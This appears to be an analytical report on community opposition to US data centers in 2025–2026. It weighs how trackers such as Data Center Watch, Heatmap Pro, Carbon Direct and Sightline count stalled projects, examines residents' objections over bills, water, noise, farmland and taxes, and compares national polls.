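Data Center Watch, however, wrote that the first quarter reflected "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". Its reasons were that communities had learned how to fight data centers, legislative sessions had created regulatory uncertainty, and the number of opposition groups had more than doubled.

Legislative sessions are an odd explanation because they happen every year. The doubling in the number of groups is weaker evidence than it looks if part of the increase came from a wider search. Communities have plausibly learned from each other, which could have a lasting effect, but nobody has a good way to measure this.

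If there was a lasting shift, later quarters should stay well above 2025 levels, even if they don't match the record. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, down from 75 in the first but close to the 48 reported for all of 2025. The trend in value is less clear, since $68 billion is well above the 2025 quarterly average of $39 billion but below the $98 billion for April to June of that year. Opposition is probably stalling many more projects than it did in 2025, though some of the increase could come from better searching.

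Data Center Watch had made a similar judgment a year earlier, when it described opposition as "a sustained and intensifying trend" in its summary for the second quarter of 2025, after $98 billion of projects stalled. If its total for 2025 is the sum of the quarters, the other three came to only $58 billion, or about $19 billion each on average. Yet Data Center Watch reported that opponents' activity accelerated sharply in the second half of 2025. The value of stalled projects then rose to $130 billion in early 2026. The amount of opposition and the value of stalled projects have not moved together from quarter to quarter, so a record or weak quarter has not been much of a guide to the next one.

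### More than half of which projects?

TechSpot reports that the 45 projects were more than half of the large data center developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter. Some other reports describe them as more than half of the large projects newly proposed that quarter. Data Center Watch's newsletter doesn't give the share, so the only public wording comes from press reports.

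A project that Data Center Watch began tracking between April and June could have been proposed years earlier, and the researchers may have noticed it only because neighbors had started to object. According to the first report, they find projects partly through petitions, social media and local news, where contested projects are much easier to spot than uncontested ones. If they usually learn of a project through objections to it, it isn't surprising that more than half of the projects they add are in trouble.

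Opponents are very unlikely to have stalled more than half of all newly proposed projects. Most large American data centers would then have run into serious trouble within three months of being announced, and local disputes rarely move that fast. Even Provident Realty Advisors' proposal in Burns Harbor, Indiana, which failed quickly, lasted from the summer of 2024 until October. TechSpot's version is easier to believe, but it supports a weaker conclusion. TechSpot concludes that resistance is affecting a large share of proposed developments, which follows only if the tracked projects are a fair sample of all proposals.

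The share also makes sense only if all 45 stalled projects belong to the larger group it is measured against. Suppose Data Center Watch began tracking 80 large projects during the quarter. If all 45 are among them, the share is 56%. But if the researchers had already been tracking 15 of the 45 since the previous year, only 30 count, and the share is 38%. The same problem arises if some of the 45 are too small to count as large. The first report included projects of about 10 MW, and the public material on the second quarter of 2026 doesn't give a minimum size for a large project.

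TechSpot's sentence implies that all 45 belong. If so, and if the share refers to the number of projects rather than their value or power, Data Center Watch began tracking fewer than 90 large projects in the quarter. There is no matching figure for the first quarter, which makes it harder to tell whether the number of stalled projects fell because there were fewer projects to stall.

### Why the 66% from 2025 is not comparable

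Data Center Watch reported that opposition had blocked or delayed 66% of the "tracked protested projects" in the second quarter of 2025. In the same summary, it reported that 53 active groups had targeted 30 projects during the quarter and that 20 projects had stalled. The 66% figure is probably 20 divided by 30.

All 30 of those projects had opponents, so the 66% is the share of opposed projects that were blocked or delayed. It excludes data centers that nobody opposed. If developers had proposed another 30 large projects that quarter without opposition, a third of the total would have been blocked or delayed, but the published figure would still have been 66%.

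Some of the coverage soon omitted the word "protested." For example, The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times story, gives the share as two-thirds of all the projects Data Center Watch was tracking.

The figures of 66% for 2025 and "more than half" for 2026 don't show that opponents have become less successful, because they may not cover the same kinds of projects. If the 2026 denominator includes projects without any opponents, more than half is a much stronger result than 66% of protested projects. If it consists mostly of contested projects, the two shares are more comparable, but the 2026 figure still covers only large projects that were new to the database, a restriction that the 2025 summary doesn't mention.

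### The third quarter

As of early December 2026, Data Center Watch doesn't appear to have released a figure for July to September. It published its last two reports nine to twelve weeks after the quarter each covered, so the next may come out before the end of the year.

Another tracker, Relae, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in those months, up from seven in the third quarter of 2025, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*. The 16 projects represented an estimated $64 billion in planned investment. Local governments formally denied seven of them and ended four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

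Relae's figures can't be added to Data Center Watch's series because they leave out delayed projects, which made up 72% of the value in its first report. Still, there is no sign in them that opposition faded over the summer. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, which is almost certainly an error for $271 billion. If so, and if the third-quarter figure and this total use the same definition, the third quarter of 2026 accounts for almost a quarter of the value Relae has counted in nearly three years.

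## Do other trackers find the same, and is local opposition the cause?

Other trackers also show a steep rise in cancellations since 2024, but most count far fewer projects than Data Center Watch, mainly because they leave out delays. Some also draw on its lists, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap, keeps the most comparable count, which covers cancellations caused by local opposition. It found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Of the 25, 21 came in the second half of the year. Data Center Watch's reported total for 2025 was 48 projects, including delays. In the first quarter of 2026, Fortune reported more than 20 cancellations, apparently from Heatmap's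 series, while Data Center Watch counted 75 projects blocked or delayed.

Heatmap measures projects in power rather than dollars. The 25 projects would have needed at least 4.7 GW, so at $10 million per megawatt they would have cost at least $47 billion. That is about 30% of the $156 billion that Data Center Watch reported for 2025, close to the 28% of value that blocked projects made up in its first report. The two counts may therefore agree fairly well when delayed projects are excluded, but costs per megawatt vary too much for this to be more than a rough check. Heatmap Pro also sells information about local opposition, so it has the same commercial interest as Data Center Watch in finding plenty of it.

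Blackridge, a market research firm, counted 61 projects canceled or paused over 15 months, or about four a month. Data Center Watch's second-quarter count works out to 15 a month.

Even counts of cancellations alone differ. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) listed four projects canceled in 2026 by late February and four more that were unlikely to go ahead, with opposition playing a key role in each. The Guardian counted 26 cancellations in December and January, compared with one in October, according to Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. The Guardian's count for those two months is higher than Heatmap's for all of 2025.

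### Carbon Direct's 46 projects

In July 2026, Carbon Direct, a company that advises businesses on energy and climate, published the most detailed study of stopped projects. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) covers 46 projects in 20 states that opposition canceled or stalled between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. It includes only AI data centers, meaning those of at least 100 MW or those that the developer described as serving AI. This would exclude several of the small projects on Data Center Watch's first list.

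The study values the projects at $137 billion to $172 billion, and its summary uses the top of the range, "more than US$170 billion". About half of the projects had a single disclosed price. The researchers estimated the value of 10 others from their power capacity or floor area, at $12 million per megawatt or $1,750 per square foot, and could not value another 11.

Gutierrez credits Data Center Watch with the most comprehensive baseline list of projects, and Heatmap Pro with finding that cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025. That rise can't come from Carbon Direct's own list, because six, 25 and the "more than 20" cancellations of early 2026 add up to more than 46. Heatmap, Fortune and Carbon Direct all report the same fourfold increase, probably from one count.

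Johnson reports that Carbon Direct has since changed its name to Relae, so the count of 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026 comes from the same company. Its clients include Microsoft and JPMorganChase. The July study advises developers to assess community risk before they choose a site and to design benefits for each host community. Relae, a consultancy with a head of community impacts, could sell them that kind of work, so it has a reason to present opposition as both serious and manageable.

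### Sightline's estimate that 30 to 50% would slip

Unlike Data Center Watch, the market intelligence firm Sightline Climate measures whether data centers open on time. Sightline Climate (2026) tracks 777 data centers above 50 MW, announced worldwide since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. In February, only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and 11 GW had only been announced. Sightline estimated that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not open by the end of the year.

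The estimate is less pessimistic than it sounds. The 11 GW is almost 70% of the total, and construction usually takes at least a year, so Sightline assumed that some developers would start late and still finish within the year.

It covers delays from any cause, including local opposition, power constraints and shortages of grid equipment, and doesn't divide the total among them. A quarter of the 140 projects had no disclosed source of power, according to Latitude Media. Delays were also common in 2025, when 26% of the 110 projects due to open were late and developers quietly revised the dates of another 10%, Semafor reported. Sightline's database contained only nine canceled projects in February, according to Axios. But Olivia Wang, who wrote the report, said a delay is often the clearest public sign that a development is dead (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Nine is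 therefore probably an undercount.

Some news outlets turned the estimate into a claim that developers had canceled half of the year's data centers. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, criticized both the coverage and the data behind it. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers through satellite images and local filings. They counted more than 5 GW under construction for two hyperscalers alone. They also argued that most announced projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026, because their developers had no permits, customers or equipment on order.

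The first criticism may not compare the same things. Sightline's 5 GW is capacity due in 2026, while a building that shows up in a satellite image may be due later. On the second criticism, the two firms disagree less than the tone suggests. Both expected many of the announced sites to miss 2026, but they disagree about whether to call that a delay. The exaggeration didn't come only from the news coverage, since the subtitle of Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, was "half of 2026 pipeline may not materialize".

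SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast to technology companies and investors, so it gains if customers distrust Sightline's. Sightline gains when a striking estimate draws attention to its paid research. But SemiAnalysis's forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months.

### Why the totals differ

| Tracker | What it counts | Causes | Period | Result |
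|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | US projects blocked or delayed | Local opposition | April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | US projects canceled | Local opposition | 2025 | 25 projects, 4.7 GW |
| Carbon Direct | US AI projects canceled or stalled | Opposition as a primary or substantial cause | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | 46 projects, $137–172 billion |
| Relae (formerly Carbon Direct) | US projects stopped | Community opposition | July to September 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion |
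| Sightline Climate | Capacity worldwide that misses its opening date | Any | 2026 | 30 to 50% of 16 GW |

Sightline starts from sites with an opening date and estimates how many will open late, whereas the other trackers start from disputes, so a project can easily be in one group and not the other. A campus that a county rejects in May 2026 might have been due to open in 2029, so it would add billions to Data Center Watch's count and nothing to Sightline's estimate for 2026. A site that opens six months late because its transformers arrived late would add only to Sightline's estimate.

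Looser measures give much larger numbers. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports that after the November midterm elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is about 40 times the capacity of Heatmap's canceled projects, but it includes projects that nobody has yet delayed.

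### How the projects ended

The way a project ended gives some indication of who ended it. Gutierrez sorts Carbon Direct's projects into five outcomes.

| Outcome | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer withdrew before a formal vote | 20 | 43% |
| Stalled by a moratorium, court order, election result or unresolved rezoning | 14 | 30% |
| Planning commission, board or council denied it | 7 | 15% |
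| Developer withdrew and revised it | 3 | 6% |
| Local government banned data centers in its zoning | 3 | 6% |

The projects add up to 47, not 46. The percentages and the study's breakdown of project values also fit a total of 47, so the researchers probably dropped one project after calculating them.

Local officials formally ended only ten of these projects, by denying them or changing the zoning. That is 30% of the total, excluding stalled projects. In Relae's third-quarter figures, officials ended 11 of the 16 projects, or 69%. Local governments may have become more willing to reject data centers, or more developers may be risking a vote. Sixteen projects are too few to be confident of either explanation, but the recent cancellations are easier to attribute because an official decision usually comes with a public record of the reasons.

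### What would show that opposition was the cause

A denial after contested hearings is about the best evidence a single case can offer that local opposition stopped a project. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the county board refused to let the developer Balico withdraw its application and then rejected the rezoning six to one, so it is hard to argue that Balico left for some other reason.

Even so, Balico might not have built its campus if the board had approved it. The plan depended on a 3,500 MW gas plant, which would have been the second largest in the country. The company would still have needed financing, customers and a lot of scarce equipment. By June 2026, several major manufacturers had sold out their main product lines for three to four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

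Researchers often have to rely on the developer's explanation for a withdrawal, and developers have reasons to be vague. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies increasingly withdraw before a vote so that opponents in other counties can't cite a public rejection. The timing of a withdrawal can help explain it. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis minutes before the council's decisive vote, which let it refile after three months instead of a year. Opposition is the obvious explanation for that withdrawal, whatever reason the company gave.

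Carbon Direct included projects whose developers gave a business reason if organized opposition was "contextually decisive", and excluded projects that failed because of grid connections or financing, even if they had also faced opposition. These rules are sensible, but applying them requires knowing which of two problems ended a project. The study also can't be used to measure how often opposition causes cancellations, because it includes only projects where opposition was judged decisive. Gutierrez acknowledges that the findings are descriptive and support no causal claims, though the summary attributes the surge in cancellations largely to community opposition.

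It also isn't always clear who counts as the opposition. Data Center Watch's account of Tract's $14 billion project in Arizona emphasizes residents' objections. Gutierrez describes almost no public testimony and attributes the project's withdrawal mostly to professional planners in two neighboring cities, who wrote formal letters objecting to the buildings' height and their fit with local plans. Residents were organizing too. Both trackers attribute the withdrawal to local opposition, but the planners might well have objected to those buildings even if nobody had minded data centers.

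A developer's next move is another clue to why a project ended. If the developer quickly proposes a similar project nearby, as Tract did, it presumably still had money and expected to find customers, so opposition probably ended the first proposal. But these are also the cases in which opposition has the least effect. When a developer never comes back, the loss may be larger, but the cause is harder to identify because a company that had run out of money wouldn't come back either.

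### Other problems that look the same

A project that lacks power, equipment or money can stall at the same point as one that residents are fighting. Construction Dive lists insufficient power, public opposition and legislation among the reasons that projects stop before construction begins. According to SemiAnalysis, connecting a new site to the grid can take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. A developer who learns this halfway through a contested rezoning may decide that it isn't worth continuing.

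Projects also run late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. The developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Late deliveries and slow installation stretched that to ten or eleven months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider fast.

The causes of a delay are often hard to separate. Oracle and STACK Infrastructure planned to power a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with on-site gas turbines. State regulators doubted that the turbines would stay within their pollution limits, and in March 2026 they postponed their decision, citing about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's plan to change its filings. The project then switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle had told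 investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now forecasts first power in 2029.

Knuhtsen and colleagues write that organized opposition slowed every step, but they treat the missing gas supply as the main constraint. Under Data Center Watch's 2025 definition, the whole campus would probably count as delayed. There is no good way to estimate how much of the two-year delay the opponents caused.

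### Do opposed projects fail more often?

The most useful evidence would compare projects that people fought with similar ones that nobody fought. Heatmap has a cancellation rate only for the first group. Its review suggests that about 40% of data centers that face sustained local opposition are eventually canceled, according to Gizmodo. At the time, Heatmap counted 770 planned projects, and people were contesting at least 99 of them, or 13%.

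Nobody seems to have published a comparable failure rate for uncontested projects, and it could be very high. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10% of the projects underway to be completed. If he is right, a 40% cancellation rate is not unusually high, and many of the contested projects that overcome local opposition will fail for other reasons.

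Suppose researchers matched 100 contested projects to 100 uncontested ones of the same size and age, with similar zoning and access to power. If 40 of the contested projects and 30 of the uncontested ones failed within three years, opposition would account for roughly ten failures. If only five of the uncontested ones failed, it would account for 35.

The matching would be difficult. Residents usually find out about a project when the developer files an application, so contested projects are probably more advanced than the average announced project and would have had better prospects without the opposition. But people may also fight hardest where they think they can win, for instance where the council already has doubts.

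There doesn't appear to be an academic dataset of project outcomes that could settle this. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted Reddit posts about data centers by stance and theme, and grouped about 13% of the opposing posts under political opposition. It studied attitudes and didn't track what happened to the projects.

Even the total number of projects is uncertain. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* gives 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030, which is about four times Heatmap's 770. The 120 or fewer projects that Data Center Watch counted as stalled in the first half of 2026 would be at most about 4% of Industrial Info Resources' total, or 16% of Heatmap's.

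### Speculative and duplicate proposals

Many proposed data centers were never likely to be built. Announcing one costs little, and developers often pursue several sites expecting only a few to work out, as Heatmap's *The Data Center Backlash Is Impossible to Miss* points out. If a developer with a single tenant proposes a $2 billion campus in each of three counties and residents stop two of them, a tracker can record $4 billion of blocked investment even though the tenant gets its data center on time.

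Heatmap uses the same habit to argue that opposition may be doing more damage than the number of cancellations suggests. If a smaller share of sites works out everywhere, developers will run late even when no single project has faced a well-known fight. That could partly explain why more than 60% of the capacity due in 2027 had, by JPMorgan's estimate, yet to break ground, though Heatmap also cites shortages of equipment and labor.

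Texas shows how large the surplus of proposals can get. In April 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the grid's record demand. More than 87% came from data centers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW as phantom demand. Speculative filings slowed after a new state law required applicants to prove they controlled a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study. The law could also end many proposals that face no local opposition.

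National figures also suggest a large surplus. Developers had disclosed 241 GW of data center capacity, but only 33% of it was under active development, according to Wood Mackenzie figures quoted in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026).

If the $68 billion of projects stalled in the second quarter had Freed's 10% chance of completion, opponents would have held up about $7 billion of data centers that would otherwise have opened. With a 33% chance, the figure would be about $22 billion. Both estimates may be too low, since a project that reaches a public hearing usually has at least a site and an application. But the full $68 billion is right only if all 45 projects would have gone ahead.

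Knuhtsen and colleagues go further and argue that opposition often defeats speculative rezonings but rarely stops a project that has funding. They put Compass's withdrawal from Prince William County, Virginia, in the speculative group. Compass was one of the two developers of Digital Gateway, the largest project in Data Center Watch's first report.

This is a good reason not to treat announced value as lost construction, but the cancellations may still do harm. Funded projects also begin as proposals without permits or equipment, and SemiAnalysis itself says it can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data center. A site a developer loses in 2026 might have opened around 2030, so a steady forecast for 2026 is very little guide to the effect of losing it.

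## Why do residents object, and how many people share their view?

Most people who oppose a local data center give environmental reasons. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports on an April 2026 Gallup poll that asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources a data center uses, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the others were worried about AI.

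Some of these objections have much better evidence than others. According to Gizmodo (2026), Elias Wachtel argued in The Atlantic that most complaints exaggerate the harm data centers do. He seems right about national water use and farmland, but less so about electricity bills and noise, and effects that are trivial for the country can still be large for one town.

### Electricity bills

When a utility builds a substation, a power line or a power plant for a data center, it recovers the cost over decades through its rates. State regulators decide how much each class of customer pays, and the usual formulas can leave households paying for part of the equipment. That risk is greatest when a data center uses less power than its developer forecast, or never opens, because the utility still has to recover what it spent.

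Scarce power can raise bills sooner. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and in Washington, DC, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and sets the price by auction. If forecast demand grows faster than companies build plants, the price rises for every plant, including those built decades ago, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year, and the next two auctions reached a price cap of roughly $330.

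PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay a large part of it.

Nationally, though, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a big new customer can reduce what everyone else pays. The researchers warned that this pattern might not continue.

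The two findings are compatible because new demand tends to lower rates while a region has spare plants and lines, and to raise them once the region has to build more at today's prices. Virginia's legislative research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), similarly found in December 2024 that data centers were covering their share of costs at the time, but that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

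Developers usually reply that they will pay the full cost of serving their sites, and many states now have large-load tariffs, which are special rates meant to ensure that they do. These tariffs can make a data center pay for its own substation, but they do much less to prevent price increases in a regional auction, where one customer's demand raises the price for everyone.

### Water

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site for cooling in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion, more than 90% of the total. But power plants often draw this water from a river or reservoir far from the data center, in which case their use doesn't reduce the neighbors' supply.

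Data centers' on-site water use is tiny nationally. The US Geological Survey estimated that the country withdrew 322 billion gallons a day in 2015. At that rate, it withdraws about as much in an hour and a quarter as data centers used for cooling in a year. The comparison somewhat understates data centers' share, because much of the water that other users withdraw goes back into rivers and evaporated cooling water doesn't, but the share would still be tiny after any reasonable correction.

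Residents usually worry about their local water supply rather than the national total. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that a Meta data center in Newton County, Georgia, used about 10% of the county's water. Evaporative cooling needs the most water on hot days, when local supplies are often lowest. JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more. The risk to a town's supply therefore depends mainly on how much water is available locally and how the data center is cooled, and residents may not learn these details until late in the process.

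Developers often respond by promising closed-loop cooling. Costa Samaras, an energy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said a closed-loop design for a 50 MW site in Nashville would probably use about as much water as other large facilities such as hospitals (Bragg, *The Nashville Zoo has become an unlikely battleground*). TechSpot reports that critics say even efficient systems can strain local water supplies at the scale of a major AI campus. Closed loops also tend to need more electricity for fans and chillers. This moves some of the water use to power plants and adds to the electricity demand that residents blame for their bills.

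### Noise and air pollution

Data centers' cooling fans make a low hum day and night. Most noise rules use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low-pitched sound, because people hear it less well. A data center can therefore comply with the limit and still bother its neighbors. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit agency, found that about a third of the state's data centers were near homes. The noise generally wasn't loud enough to damage hearing, but because it never stopped, it affected some residents' well-being.

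In Nashville, the developer DC Blox promised to keep noise at the property line to 65 decibels, about the level of a business office. Many towns set a lower limit near homes at night. Neil Carter, an environmental scientist at the University of Michigan, said there was almost no data on how noise and light from data centers affect wildlife. Heather Kostick, of the University of Pennsylvania, said a low hum could interfere with elephants and cassowaries, which communicate through low-frequency vibrations.

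Backup diesel generators pollute the air, mostly during outages and short tests. JLARC judged their use minimal and thought existing regulations largely controlled the harm. Gas turbines that supply everyday power are a more serious concern because they can run all the time. In Memphis, Tennessee, environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines at Elon Musk's xAI data center in the spring of 2025, before the company had an air permit for any of them. The company said temporary turbines didn't need one, and the county health department permitted 15 that July.

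### Farmland

Developers often want to build on farmland. In Saline, Michigan, where Related Digital is building a $16 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI, many residents worried about losing farmland, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*. In Trenton, Ohio, residents spent months fighting a 250 MW data center on former farmland and then petitioned to ban data centers above 25 MW, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). The Trenton site was already in the city's industrial park, so the city had decided to give up farming there before the data center project began.

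Data centers won't use up the country's farmland. If all 3,146 projects that Industrial Info Resources expects to start by 2030 were built on 500 acres of farmland each, they would take about 1.6 million acres, or less than 0.2% of the total. Many would need much less land than that, and many will never be built.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the effects on a particular place. A farmer who sells land may profit greatly, while the neighbors get a view of a windowless building and sometimes new transmission lines. Once one data center has a substation and high-voltage power, the land around it becomes more attractive for other data centers, so residents may be right to expect that a single project will turn their area into an industrial district.

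### Tax breaks and jobs

In Gallup's survey, two-thirds of people who favored a local data center cited economic benefits, with 55% mentioning jobs and only 13% mentioning tax revenue. The evidence suggests that tax revenue is the larger benefit.

A typical 250,000-square-foot data center in Virginia employs about 50 people full-time, about half of them contractors, according to JLARC. Construction can employ about 1,500 at its peak, but that work ends when the building opens, and many of the workers may come from elsewhere. A region that keeps building data centers can keep its construction workers busy for years, but a rural county with one project generally can't.

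Local tax revenue can be large because counties tax the equipment as well as the building, and companies replace expensive chips every few years. In five Virginia localities with established data center industries, JLARC found that data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. Data centers add no children to schools and few cars to roads, so a county can keep most of the money or use it to lower taxes on homes.

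States often give up tax revenue to attract data centers. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against corporate subsidies, reported in April 2025 that at least ten states were losing more than $100 million a year. It isn't clear how much of this the states would have collected without the exemptions, since some companies would have built in another state. Others might have come anyway to be near their customers or existing data centers.

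Some communities oppose data centers even when they know how much revenue they would give up. Matthews, North Carolina, was ready to reject one that would have funded half the city's budget. President Trump has accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Rejecting a data center could be expensive for a poor county that would receive most of the property tax.

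### Secrecy

Some residents object to how officials and developers negotiate data center deals, whatever they think of the data centers themselves. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data centers had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies. Developers want secrecy because landowners raise their prices when they hear a rich company is buying, and because competitors could learn their plans. Officials agree to it because they fear losing the project to another county.

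Secrecy also makes the other objections harder to answer. When residents don't know who will use a site, how it will cool its servers or how much power it needs, they have to guess and have good reason to assume the worst. Two weeks after a petition began in Lawrence County, Tennessee, its organizer complained that elected officials still weren't answering questions about health and the environment (McCann (2026), in *Over 3,000 Petition Signatures & Next Steps*). Publishing the plans earlier might reassure some residents whose fears, about water for example, are wrong, but it probably wouldn't win over people who dislike the location.

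### Dislike of AI itself

It is harder to tell how much opposition comes from people's feelings about AI. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia ran an experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), published in October, concluded that people judged the other three on their own drawbacks and benefits, but judged data centers by how they felt about the AI industry.

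People's views of AI could help explain why opposition to local data centers is high, but they can't easily explain why it rose in 2026. Opposition increased by 12 percentage points between the spring and summer, while expectations of AI barely changed, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In the summer, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 42% in the spring.

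The heaviest AI users oppose local data centers almost as often as people who haven't used AI in the past month (60% against 64%). The two groups differ much more in their views of AI itself, which 29% of the heaviest users and 54% of nonusers expected to harm the country. Dislike of AI is therefore probably not the main reason people oppose data centers.

The two studies may be measuring different things. Someone can use a chatbot every day, think it will benefit the country, and still distrust the companies that make it or resent their wealth. Such distrust or resentment would fit the Virginia experiment. But the simpler explanation for the Annenberg result is that most people don't want a large industrial building nearby, even for a product they like.

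### What the polls found

National polls in 2026 all found that opponents outnumbered supporters by a wide margin, but their headline figures for opposition ranged from 49% to 71%. Much of that range comes from differences in the answer options. Gallup, which normally surveys about 1,000 adults, offered four options, from strongly favor to strongly oppose. The University of Virginia's survey of more than 3,200 adults, described in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), also allowed "no opinion." Annenberg, which surveyed 1,320 adult citizens in the summer, let people say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers in their area.

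| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Neutral answer offered | Oppose | Support | Opponents as a share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Yes | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | No | 71% | 27% | 72% |
| National Security Institute | June | Yes | 65% | Under 20% | About 78% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Yes | 61% | 14% | 81% |

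Among people who took a side, Gallup and Annenberg found nearly the same level of opposition in the spring, even though their overall figures differed by 22 points. By the same measure, opposition grew between spring and summer, although comparing Gallup's overall 71% with Annenberg's later 61% would suggest that it fell.

Gallup and the University of Virginia also specified that the data center would support AI, while Annenberg's summary describes a question about new data centers in general. Naming AI probably didn't make people much more hostile, because Gallup's spring poll didn't find noticeably more opposition than Annenberg's among respondents who took a side. Two polls can't rule out a small effect, though.

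The share who are strongly opposed varies much less, from 44% in Annenberg's summer poll to 45% in Virginia's and 48% in Gallup's. A neutral option seems mainly to attract people with weaker views. Strong opponents probably matter most to a county board, because they are the ones who come to hearings and vote on the issue.

Other surveys had similar results. A Decision Desk poll conducted by SurveyMonkey found 69% opposed and only 4% strongly in support, according to TechRadar. Gizmodo described a June survey that found growing opposition, when a similar one nine months earlier had found people about evenly divided. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Heatmap found more than half of Americans supported a moratorium on data center development. Supporting a moratorium is different from opposing a nearby data center, though. Someone can want a temporary halt everywhere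 but accept a data center nearby under better rules, or want data centers built as long as they go somewhere else.

Opposition has probably grown since 2025. The National Security Institute compares its own figure with polls from six months earlier, in which a little under half of the public was willing to support a local data center, but the difference could partly come from the polls asking different questions. Annenberg asked the same question twice, about four months apart, and found a 12-point rise. By then data centers were constantly in the news, so people who had never thought about them had heard of the objections.

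Only 23% of Americans thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who knew there was, according to a survey in Fortune (2026). Most respondents were therefore giving their opinion of a data center they had to imagine. Opinion could become milder where people get used to a quiet building that pays a lot of tax, or harsher where the building hums all night, and national polls can't show which is more common.

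Gallup asks about local nuclear plants in the same way. In the same March survey, 53% opposed one, and opposition has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Americans would apparently rather live near a nuclear plant than a data center. That may be partly because data center proposals are common, while no developer is trying to build a reactor near most Americans.

The University of Virginia researchers also asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would have to be to change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Paying everyone in a median-sized county $10,000 would cost $240 million, or about 16% of the announced value of an average project in Data Center Watch's second-quarter count. The rebate was hypothetical, and someone who hopes for a real offer has a reason to name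 a high price. Still, the answers suggest that many opponents see a data center as a burden that a developer could compensate them for, while a sizable minority does not want one at any realistic price.

### Republicans and Democrats

Opposition is common in both parties but stronger among Democrats. In Gallup's poll, 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans. Annenberg found that 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed local data centers.

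Conservative Republicans were more likely than moderate Republicans to oppose a local data center, by 53% to 44%, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's climate communication program, said he wasn't sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were.

Democratic and Republican voters may object for different reasons. In the University of Virginia survey, both groups used "water" and "power" most often when explaining their opposition, but Democrats mentioned the environment much more. Rural conservatives may care more about property, the character of a town, or large companies making private deals with their officials. In Fortune (2025), Elena Schlossberg, who has campaigned for years against data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, described the conflict as one between residents and people who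 want to industrialize the place where those residents live.

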